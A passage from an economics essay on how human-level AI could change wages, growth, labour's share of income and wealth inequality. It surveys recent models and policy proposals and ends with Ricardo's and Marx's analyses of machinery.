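Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before human-level AI. If a few of them moved to an area without AI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive economy no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add, and earn, at least that much where they are.

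Restrepo's guarantee also holds in Korinek and Suh's model, even though their simulated wage ends up 64 per cent below its starting level. In Restrepo's proof, the economy begins with workers and no computing power, whereas Korinek and Suh's economy begins with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Their workers earn 1.40 at the start because the machines still depend on their labour. They would earn 0.50 without machines, and they earn the same amount after full automation. The guarantee is only relative to a world without machines, so a worker's pay can still fall from one year to the next.

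The guarantee also fails if production needs something that nobody can make more of, because workers in the AI-free area would have to compete with AI companies for it. This is why scarce land or minerals lower wages in Korinek and Suh's model. Suppose land receives a fifth of all income, machines and workers are interchangeable, and together they receive the rest:

Y = B × (K + L)^0.8 × M^0.2

Here M is the fixed amount of land, K and L are the numbers of machines and workers, and B is the general level of productivity. If the combined number of machines and workers grows tenfold, output and landowners' income both rise 6.3-fold, but the wage falls by 37 per cent because ten times as many machines and workers share the same land. To keep wages steady, productivity would have to rise by 58 per cent for each such tenfold increase.

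Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and rents together would still rise. Workers who own no land would receive none of the rents, however, so they could still be worse off.

The effect of better algorithms on wages also depends on which work they improve. In the formula with computing power, suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for every kind of work. Each unit of computing then produces twice as much, while replacing a worker takes half as many units, so the wage doesn't change. If the improvement applies only to one person's work, replacing her still takes half as many units, but each unit becomes only slightly more valuable to the economy as a whole, so her wage nearly halves.

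Science could raise wages again. In an extension of the model, AI also does research, and new ideas make workers and machines more productive alike. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, at a rate set by a parameter β. If computing power grows at a rate g, then in the long run

technology grows at g/β, and output at g + g/β

With g at 30 per cent a year and β at 3, technology grows by 10 per cent a year and output by 40 per cent. The wage is now technology × A × c, so it also grows by 10 per cent a year, while labour's share of income shrinks by roughly 30 per cent a year. Wages are still "decoupled from output", as Restrepo puts it, but a worker's pay would double about every seven years.

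In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek also find that full automation of production would robustly raise growth and lower the labour share, but that wages may rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change. None of these three factors concerns when human-level AI arrives.

### If some work resists automation

Restrepo's results require machines to take over every bottleneck. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on an observation William Baumol made in 1967. As farming and manufacturing become more productive, their output gets cheaper and their share of the economy often shrinks, while the share of services that improve slowly grows.

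Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much difference such "weak links" make. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at work that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and the output of all other work stayed the same. GDP would rise by a factor of

[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies the formula to three values of s.

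| Work that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | ×1.01 | ×1.02 | ×1.06 |
| Half of all paid labour (a third of GDP) | ×1.2 | ×1.5 | ×3.4 |
| 95% of GDP | ×3.6 | ×20 | ×8,000 |

Unlimited free software would add about 2 per cent to GDP with an elasticity of 0.5, and less with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Their second case, which covers a third of GDP, is meant to represent all cognitive work. The formula understates how far GDP could rise in a real economy, because it leaves displaced workers idle. If they moved into the remaining work and raised its output by half, GDP would be 50 per cent higher than the formula gives. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. The best evidence on the elasticity comes from an economy in which machines could not do most cognitive work.

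For the long run, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. Research improves machines, so firms automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. They base one simulation on US private business, where they estimate that machines have improved at a typical task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above their old trend. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer sector, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth exceeds 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

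An infinite income is a sign that the model has left something out. The result is also sensitive to small changes in how strongly growth feeds back on itself. Growth explodes if the measure of this feedback exceeds one. In the private-business simulation the measure is 0.95, which implies growth of 19 per cent a year in the very long run. At 0.90, growth would be 9 per cent. The historical estimates behind these numbers aren't that precise, because Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

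The choice of end state matters most for the labour share. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve at those tasks, and labour's share rises towards 100 per cent. If machines take over those tasks too, growth explodes and labour's share goes to zero, as in Restrepo's model. In the private-business simulation, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

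So the two models differ less in what full automation would do than in whether it happens. They also differ in which tasks humans would do last. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, and their examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten and rewiring an old building. In Restrepo's model, growth can continue while the supply of a task stays fixed, as long as the task's price would not rise forever. By that test, rewiring buildings looks like a bottleneck, but professional sport, which Jones and Tonetti also list, does not.

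Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Critics think this could happen quickly. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks, whereas real companies would aim their research at the weak links, where the rewards are greatest. The model also doesn't separate AI research from other research, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Both criticisms seem right, although neither includes a model of how much faster growth would be. A blog post, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in the fastest scenario of the version of the model it discusses. The forecasts differ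 partly because the post expects automation to happen earlier.

### When growth brings the date forward

Restrepo finds that even AI scientists don't cause an explosion, but that result depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a fixed rate, however rich the economy becomes. An explosion becomes possible if the only change is that a constant share of output buys computers at a constant price. With β at 3, technology rises with the cube root of computing power, so output and purchases of new computers both rise with computing power to the power 4/3. Every eightfold increase in computing power then doubles its growth rate. If that rate starts at 30 per cent a year, the first eightfold increase takes 5 years, the next 2.5 and the one after that 1.25, so computing power in the model becomes infinite after 10 years. In practice, technology would lag behind such a rapid expansion,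 which would lengthen these times, and shortages of energy or materials would end it at some point.

Epoch AI built this loop into *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy. In each period, investors spend money on chips, data centres and research into better hardware and algorithms. This spending increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of tasks, and more copies of it can work on each one. This raises output, and part of the increase pays for the next round of investment.

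Users of the model can change the parameters that decide how fast this goes:

- how much effective compute full automation requires;
- how easily one task can substitute for another;
- how much each dollar of research improves chips and algorithms;
- how much extra it costs to expand chip factories and data centres quickly;
- how close hardware can get to its physical limits, and whether a fixed resource such as land holds back output.

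Simulated growth reaches roughly 30 per cent a year, which counts as explosive on Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. The simulation assumes an ideal planner who invests whatever is best for consumers over the long run and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much computing it takes to automate a given amount of work. Real investors don't know this and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they would invest less. Epoch AI offers optional settings for both problems. It also acknowledges that the model ignores shortages of training data and the appearance of new tasks, and that it treats all progress in algorithms as a single number. Most of these simplifications make growth look faster, but the model also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes growth look slower.

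The loop's effect on the date of full automation matters more than the 30 per cent. Suppose full automation needs 100 times today's effective compute. If AI earns enough to keep investment booming and effective compute quadruples every year, full automation is 3.3 years away. If disappointing revenue makes investors pull back and effective compute only doubles every year, it is 6.6 years away. A forecast that AI will have little economic effect in the next few years is therefore a reason to expect human-level AI later. In the notation used for forecasters A and B, P(c) for 2035 depends on Y in 2030.

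### AI research that speeds itself up

The second loop can run inside a single company. Better AI does more AI research, which produces better algorithms and so even better AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this loop with the economic one in a model where advances in one field also help researchers in others. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

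The six years start once AI can do all software research, so this forecast is conditional and doesn't support an early arrival date. Six years is still remarkably short compared with the roughly 40 years in Jones and Tonetti's fastest simulation.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the conditions for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. E is the percentage by which the yearly flow of improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If E is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If E is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by 15 per cent, so progress accelerates by itself. If E is 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent, so growth slows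 towards zero. According to historical studies of software, good algorithms alone don't get E above 1, so the rest of the increase would have to come from AI doing the research.

To estimate whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so this term is about 1. Ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the third term is estimated at about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises effective research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7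 and Opus 4.8.

The only evidence for the middle term is rough. In a survey for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

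A second estimate comes from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimate is that progress doubled from its historical rate and that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that is a speed-up of less than 4 per cent a point. But an average over 20 months is a poor guide to the newest models. If the whole speed-up came from the last four points, the loop would already be at the threshold. The wide range around METR's estimate also makes this calculation imprecise.

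The threshold depends on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite one that puts the increase at tenfold. With that figure and everything else the same, the threshold drops to 7 per cent, below the staff survey's 9 per cent. It is just as easy to justify a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company finds AI useful, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than before. If effort now grows sixfold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research is lower and the threshold rises to 25 per cent, which weakens the case for a strong loop. The laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between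 people, experiments and AI.

Other evidence shows that AI's contribution to AI research is growing but far from complete. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Recent models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on well-defined optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. If AI does most of a researcher's job very well and the rest poorly, the tasks it does poorly are weak links that limit its overall contribution.

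Chips may be another weak link. By one estimate, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, such as experiments, and even a thousand brilliant AI researchers would still have to wait for computing time. Some improvements in algorithms also help only in larger training runs. If those are typical, the research loop can't run far ahead of the economic loop that pays for data centres. Data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

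Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own once AI does the research: 50 per cent for better software, 65 per cent for better chip designs and 80 per cent for making more chips. It gives only qualitative reasons for these odds, which rest on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that was still forthcoming. The software loop is the fastest of the three but, on these odds, the least likely to be enough on its own.

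Even a self-sustaining loop might barely affect GDP at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI research needs, such as writing and testing code, from the broad ones that most jobs need. The narrow abilities could improve faster and faster for some time while the broad ones stall until there is better data or a new idea. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited progress in software alone is worth about 2 per cent of GDP. But AI researchers might discover how to make AI learn unfamiliar jobs from very little data, and the gap between narrow and broad abilities would then close quickly.

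A forecaster therefore can't take a date from one source and a growth rate from another without checking how each treats these loops. Lifland and colleagues expect an automated AI researcher in 2027 largely because AI is already speeding up research. Jones and Tonetti get their slow acceleration from a model in which AI has no special effect on its own development. Combining the two forecasts would describe an economy in which AI strongly speeds up its own development until it reaches human level, and then stops doing so.

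## How conclusions about inequality depend on speed and on the end state

A forecast that AI will increase inequality can mean that wages will fall, that workers will receive a smaller share of national income, that the gap between household incomes will widen, or that fewer people will own most of the wealth. Any of these can happen without the others. Which of them follow from human-level AI depends mostly on how fast automation proceeds and whether people continue to do any important work.

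### Wages, labour share, household income and wealth

Suppose output rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while the labour share falls from 60 to 15 per cent. Total wages rise 2.5-fold, from 60 to 150, while income from capital rises more than 21-fold, from 40 to 850. Suppose also that the economy consists of 100 households that all earn the same wage. The richest ten own 90 per cent of the capital, and the other 90 share the rest equally.

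| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage per household | 0.6 | 1.5 | ×2.5 |
| Labour share | 60% | 15% | −45 points |
| Income of each of the richest ten | 4.2 | 78 | ×19 |
| Income of each of the other 90 | 0.64 | 2.4 | ×3.8 |
| Wealth owned by the richest ten | 90% | 90% | none |

Wealth is no more concentrated than before, but the richest households' incomes rise from 6.5 to 32 times everyone else's because most income now comes from owning capital. If all 100 households owned equal amounts of capital, the same fall in the labour share would leave each of them ten times as rich.

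The example assumes that everyone keeps a job at the same wage. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, workers in cognitive occupations together earn 31 per cent less in 2030 than they would without AI. Other workers gain nearly as much in total as these workers lose, and capital income is 81 per cent higher.

### Fast or slow, with or without human work

The table below combines the speed of change with the end state. Change is slow if investment and workers' moves to new jobs keep up with automation. Work "stays human" if people keep doing tasks that output depends on or that buyers spend a lot on, either because machines can't do them or because buyers insist on a person. A few surviving crafts would not count. All four cells assume that ownership stays concentrated and that governments add no new redistribution.

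| | Important work stays human | Machines can do all important work |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | Displaced workers mostly find other jobs, some at lower pay. Average wages rise with output. Owners' share of income levels off. *Assumes that displaced workers can do the work that remains.* | Displaced workers find jobs until late in the process. Average wages rise for years, then fall or stop keeping up with output. Owners end up with nearly all income. *Assumes that machines can multiply without limit.* |
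| **Fast change** | Displaced workers face long unemployment or pay cuts. Average wages may fall, then recover. Owners make large gains, part of which later passes to workers. *Assumes that investment eventually catches up.* | Displaced workers can't recover by changing jobs. Average wages may fall early and then settle at what a machine doing the same work would earn. Owners get nearly all income sooner. *Assumes unlimited machines and rapid adoption.* |

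Owners' gains in the bottom-left cell are partly temporary, because the return on capital falls as investors build more of it. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in 2030 is about 2 per cent above its path without AI, but it would be 5.5 per cent above if capital had fully adjusted. In standard models where people still do some of the work, workers eventually receive the whole productivity gain.

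In most models, slow change is easier on workers, but it can also make governments less likely to help them. In a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded in June 2026, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, gave the example of American telephone operators. Their jobs disappeared gradually between 1920 and 1940, and many operators moved into lower-paid work. Imas argued that governments would treat a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points as an emergency, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic, but might do little if people moved gradually into lower-paid jobs.

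An earlier arrival date does not by itself move the economy to another row or column. If full automation takes ten years and begins in 2030, a worker who is 50 in 2026 and plans to retire at 67 will be 54 when it starts. If it begins in 2045, she will already have retired, but a child who is five in 2026 will be 24 and looking for a first job. If the worker saves £5,000 a year at a real return of 4 per cent, she will have about £21,000 by 2030 and £118,000 by her retirement in 2043. The later start changes whose wages are at risk and how much they can save beforehand, but average wages and the labour share follow the same path 15 years later. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, even changing the speed of full automation left the final wage the same.

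The arrival date and the end state are harder to separate for particular families. If fortunes persist once labour has lost its value, a person who has had 15 more years to save might leave descendants permanently better off. The date could then affect who ends up rich, even though it would not affect workers' share of national income.

### The argument for extreme inequality

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that labour's share will tend to zero after full automation and that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. They take the economist Thomas Piketty's account of wealth, which they think is wrong about the past, and apply it to a future in which machines can replace people. They make no claim about when that future will arrive. The argument has five premises:

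1. **Capital becomes a good substitute for labour.** Until now, extra machines have needed workers, so when the rich saved more, the return on capital fell and wages rose. A review of 2,419 estimates strongly supports this for the United States. Robots that need no workers would end this correction.
2. **Capital keeps growing.** Income from capital then dwarfs wages, although wages themselves may be very high.
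3. **Ownership is very unequal.** The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies.
4. **The rich accumulate faster.** They save more of their income and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers.
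5. **The usual ways of catching up disappear.** People without capital can no longer get rich by working or founding companies, and poor countries can no longer grow quickly by giving underused workers better equipment.

The evidence for the third premise is strong. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of public shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Property makes up about half of that poorer group's wealth, and a modest house is of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think income inequality could reach a Gini coefficient of about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

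Under the fourth premise, this high level becomes a widening gap. Suppose two families both earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth, but one reinvests 80 per cent of that income and the other 60 per cent. Their wealth grows by 16 and 12 per cent a year, so the ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 20 years. It is less certain that the rich will also keep earning higher returns. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, but AI might make it easier to pool small savings or to value companies that are hard for outsiders to judge.

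The case for a global tax on capital comes from ruling out the alternatives. A tax on natural resources could raise at most about 5 per cent of world income, because that is all they earn. A national capital tax would drive investment abroad faster than it does today. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries responds to a tax rise in one by putting all new investment in the other, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade when the return is 5 per cent, but within a year when the return is 100 per cent.

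Trammell and Patel have since narrowed their claim that no other tax would work. In notes added after publication, they accept that a consumption tax could also equalise what people have to spend. In the simplest version of their model, a flat consumption tax would not discourage saving if the revenue were shared equally among everyone. But capital would still belong to very few people, and Trammell and Patel fear the political power this would give those owners. Their argument for taxing capital therefore depends on a judgement about political power as well as a forecast of incomes.

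### Whether capital can keep growing

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that labour's share may fall a long way but doubts that it will reach zero. Firms will pay less for each additional machine as machines become plentiful. Savers will finance another machine only if its earnings cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. Accumulation stops when the return firms will pay falls to the return savers need, so capital can grow without limit only if that never happens.

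A simple production formula shows how much can depend on this. Let output be

Y = 0.25 × (√K + √L)²

which has an elasticity of substitution of 2. However much capital there is, another unit always earns more than 25 per cent a year. If machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year and savers want 3 per cent for waiting, a return of 13 per cent is enough, so capital grows for ever and labour's share tends to zero. Albrecht considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible for advanced AI hardware, because new models quickly make old ones obsolete. Savers would then need 33 per cent. Capital would stop growing at about ten units per worker, and labour would keep 24 per cent of income.

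Obsolescence is probably a weaker barrier than this calculation suggests. Hardware loses value quickly because equally good hardware keeps getting cheaper. If a £100 machine has to earn £33 a year and an equivalent machine costs £70 the following year, the new one has to earn only £23 a year. After five years of such price cuts, a new machine has to earn less than £6 a year, so firms can keep adding machines long after the earnings from each have fallen. If progress stops, hardware no longer loses value for this reason. A shortage of land or energy could limit the number of machines more reliably, but landowners and energy companies would then collect much of the income that workers had lost.

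Albrecht describes another route to a zero labour share, in which machines become perfect substitutes for people and labour becomes worthless. Calling labour worthless is an overstatement, since workers in Restrepo's model still earn a wage after computers can fully replace them.

His objection to the capital tax is stronger. If savers insist on keeping 3 per cent, a 50 per cent tax on their net return means machines must earn 6 per cent after depreciation, or 36 per cent before it. In the example, investors build less, so capital settles at 5.2 units per worker instead of 9.8, and the wage falls by 21 per cent. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would be about 6 per cent worse off in the long run than without the tax. Global coordination would not help, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

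This result depends on savers refusing to accept a return below 3 per cent. If the rich save out of habit or for the sake of power, they bear more of the tax themselves. The result matters most while people live mainly on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of national income, a capital tax can do little harm by lowering them, and its main drawback is slower growth. A tax that suits the economy Trammell and Patel describe could therefore hurt workers if a government introduced it decades too early.

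### Whether people will keep paying for people

Labour could also keep a large share of income if buyers want a person to do the work. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the "relational sector" and includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff as well as artists. As machines make other things cheap, people become richer and spend more on these services. The highest-income fifth of US households already spends 4.3 times as much overall as the lowest-income fifth, and the gap is wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink, but not to zero.

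Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that even a mild taste for human work could be enough. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods, L the quantity of human services, and people's satisfaction

u = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live well without any human services. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the last, so in a competitive market the price of these goods falls as machines make more of them. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9 per cent when K is 1 to 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10, even though machine output has grown tenfold.

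Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, chiefly because machines will also produce things that nobody has thought of yet. New products have absorbed spending in the past that people might have expected to go to human performers. A Mongolian in the distant past, for example, might have predicted that people would spend everything on singers once horses, yurts and yoghurt were plentiful. Some machine-made goods, such as weapons, also stay valuable in any quantity because each buyer wants more than its rivals have. Limited time may also reduce demand for human work. A concert by human musicians takes an evening, so people may turn down even a free ticket if machines offer a far better way to spend that time.

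In the recorded conversation, Imas objected that performers are the wrong comparison. A medical practice might automate everything except explaining a diagnosis, and patients might pay a lot to have a human doctor do that. The relational sector would then be much larger than arts, entertainment and recreation, which account for 1.1 per cent of US GDP.

Present spending can't settle the dispute, because rich families who pay for restaurants and private tutors may want human company or may be buying the only good version available. Experiments can separate these motives. In one by Imas and Graelin Mandel, making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44 per cent if a person had made it but by 21 per cent if AI had been involved. However, art prints are an unusually favourable case for human work, and Imas says that economists lack comparable data for most jobs. History supports Trammell's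 argument about new products, so a small but positive labour share seems a safer guess than a large one. Even that small share might go mainly to a few celebrities, leaving most people dependent on capital or transfers.

### Policies for temporary and permanent losses

If people still do important work, displaced workers mainly need help until they can move into it. Unemployment insurance replaces part of their income, and retraining prepares them for jobs that will last. But in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, keeping cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI would take transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20 per cent better off. The economy could afford this, but no government has ever paid transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

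How long such support has to last depends on its aim. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate AI's Impact* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of those who build it. Suppose one worker of each kind starts at 100. Later the replaceable worker earns 60 and the builder 160, and later still they earn 40 and 600. Restoring the replaceable worker to 100 requires a 25 per cent tax on the builder at the intermediate stage but only 10 per cent at the end. The tax needed to give both the same income rises from 31 to 47 per cent. As AI improves, compensating workers for their losses can therefore require a lower tax rate, while equalising incomes requires a higher one.

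Jackson and Kanik also find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits raises too little at first to compensate displaced workers, though it eventually raises enough. In their competitive economy, all income goes to workers of some kind, so its tax rates don't apply to a future in which capital owners receive almost all income.

In that future, retraining would only move people between jobs in which machines hold down pay, and temporary insurance would run out. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* compares permanent alternatives. In its model, AI software becomes so abundant that its share of income shrinks toward zero, while the computers and robots that run it become the bottleneck and receive nearly all income. Only policies that redistribute that income have a lasting effect on inequality. The table combines these results with the arguments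 above.

| Policy | Important work stays human | Machines can do all important work |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and temporary insurance | Help workers reach jobs that last | Relief that runs out |
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | Narrows income gaps but may lower wages | Narrows income gaps but slows growth |
| Capital shares for everyone | Spread ownership | Spread ownership, and payments grow with capital |
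| Tax on use of AI models ("token tax") | Useful at first, then fades | Useful at first, then fades |
| Consumption tax that funds a basic income | Narrows income gaps without discouraging saving | Works less well if AI systems use much of the output themselves |

The result for the token tax assumes that software companies can't keep prices far above costs. A firm with no close rivals might do so for a long time, and the tax would then keep its value.

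A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, and its effect depends on how governments fund and adjust it. A fixed payment of £10,000 is a quarter of an average income of £40,000, but only 2.5 per cent once the average has risen tenfold. "Universal basic capital" avoids this by giving each person a share of the returns on capital, which grows with the economy. The shares must not be transferable, or people who needed money would sell them and ownership would become concentrated again.

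In the opening example of 100 households, a public fund that took 20 per cent of everyone's capital would pay each household 0.08 before the tenfold growth and 1.7 after it, which is more than the wage of 1.5. After the growth, the richest ten would each have about 16 times the income of each of the others, instead of 32 times. The government could set up the fund without knowing whether labour would keep its share of income, because the fund would pay out little if it did and a great deal if it didn't. But the fund's shares would have to be taken from someone, and if investors expected the government to take more later, they would save less, as they would under a capital tax.

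## Ricardo and Marx on machinery and workers

In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter called "On Machinery" to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, correcting his long-held view that labour-saving machines benefited every class, apart from some inconvenience while workers changed trades. He now thought that machines were often very harmful to workers. Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), agreed that they did harm but thought the economy would keep renewing it. Their arguments cover when employers buy machines, what happens to the workers whom the machines replace and, in one of Marx's notebooks, how the process might end.

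### Ricardo's example

Ricardo traced his mistake to the assumption that a country's net income and gross income always rise together. Gross income here means everything the country produces, and net income the part left for landlords and capitalists after workers receive what they need to live on. A machine that raises net income while lowering gross income can therefore leave workers worse off.

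Ricardo's example is a capitalist who farms and makes other necessities. The man has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other goods that he uses to pay his workers. Over a year they produce £15,000 of necessities. He keeps £13,000 for the next year's wages and consumes the other £2,000, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital.

One year he has half his workers build a machine. He pays the usual wages but ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 of necessities. After consuming his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to employ people.

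| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

At an illustrative wage of £25 a year, the capitalist would employ 520 workers before the change and 220 after it. He still has £20,000 of capital, although £14,500 of it is now in buildings, tools and the machine, and he still makes a profit of £2,000 a year. He has a reason to build the machine because, as Ricardo explained, whoever first uses one makes large profits until competitors copy it. After that, his £2,000 buys more because goods are cheaper.

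The jobs disappear because the capitalist pays wages out of last year's stock, and half of that year's work went into building a machine. A modern company can borrow to buy machines and pay wages out of current sales, so it doesn't have to cut its payroll for this reason. Gross output also falls by half in the example, whereas output rises in all three of Korinek and colleagues' AI scenarios.

### Saving, gradual change and horses

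Ricardo expected the harm to workers to be temporary, because cheaper goods would let the capitalist save more while living as well as before, and his savings would employ people. He wrote that these savings would "soon" exceed what workers had lost, but gave no figures. If the machine made goods 20 per cent cheaper, the capitalist could live on £1,600 and save £400 a year. Reinvesting the savings at 10 per cent would replace the missing £7,500 in about 11 years. If half of each addition to his capital went on more machinery, it would take over 16 years, by which time a worker who lost his job at 45 would be past 60.

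Ricardo had also assumed a sudden invention only to make the principle clear. He thought that in practice inventions come gradually and mostly affect how people use new savings. If the capitalist adds £2,000 to his original £20,000 and spends half of it on machinery, the fund for wages rises from £13,000 to £14,000, while its share of his capital falls from 65 to 64 per cent. Demand for labour keeps growing, though more slowly than capital. The same machine can eliminate hundreds of jobs or none, depending on whether its owner pays for it out of the existing wage fund or new savings. Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment has a similar structure.

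A shorter example in the chapter is a closer parallel to AI. A farmer employs 100 men and finds that the food that supports 50 of them could instead feed horses that produce more. If he replaces those 50 men, his profit and the farm's total output can both rise while demand for labour falls. The men lose because the horses eat the food that would have gone to them. Computers and people also both need land and energy, and Restrepo's guarantee about wages fails when such resources are scarce. Ricardo thought the displaced men might still find work in manufacturing or as servants if the farm's output rose enough.

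How the rich spent their money therefore mattered to workers. A landlord who spends £10,000 on fine furniture employs the people who make it. If he buys food and clothing instead, he employs about as many people to produce them, and can then use these goods to keep servants as well. Imas's hope that rich people will keep paying for human services loosely resembles this argument, but it rests on a taste for human company.

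Ricardo still did not favour restricting machinery. He argued that owners who could not use machines at home would take their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody in Britain, whereas machines used at home still needed people to build and run them. Human-level AI could by definition do both jobs, so the machines would no longer need those people.

### When an employer buys a machine

A machine saves labour if making it takes less work than it replaces. Marx pointed out that employers instead compare the machine's price with the wages it would save. The two comparisons differ because, in his theory, workers create more value than they receive in wages. He called this excess surplus value and considered it the source of profit.

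In one of Marx's examples, 150 men earn £3,000 a year between them. If they create twice their wages in value, a ratio he uses nearby, that value is £6,000. A £4,000 machine that did a year of their work would save labour, because it would contain two-thirds of the labour it replaced. But an employer would not buy it, because it would save only £3,000 in wages.

Low wages therefore delay the adoption of machines. Marx reported that the English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because stone-breakers earned so little, and that women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses. Laws that made labour more expensive hastened adoption. When the Factory Acts limited children's hours, woollen manufacturers needed two sets of children to cover a day. Parents would not accept lower pay for the half-timers, so the manufacturers replaced the children with machines.

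Ricardo had also written that machines often cannot be used until wages rise. He expected America to use less machinery than England because he thought its cheap food kept labour cheap relative to machines. Marx, applying much the same rule, noted that some machines invented in England were used only in North America. The rule is sound, but forecasting with it also requires an accurate estimate of wages.

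Marx added that automation in one trade can slow it in others. Workers displaced by machines look for work in other trades and push down wages there, which gives employers less reason to buy machines. Many later forecasts leave out this feedback.

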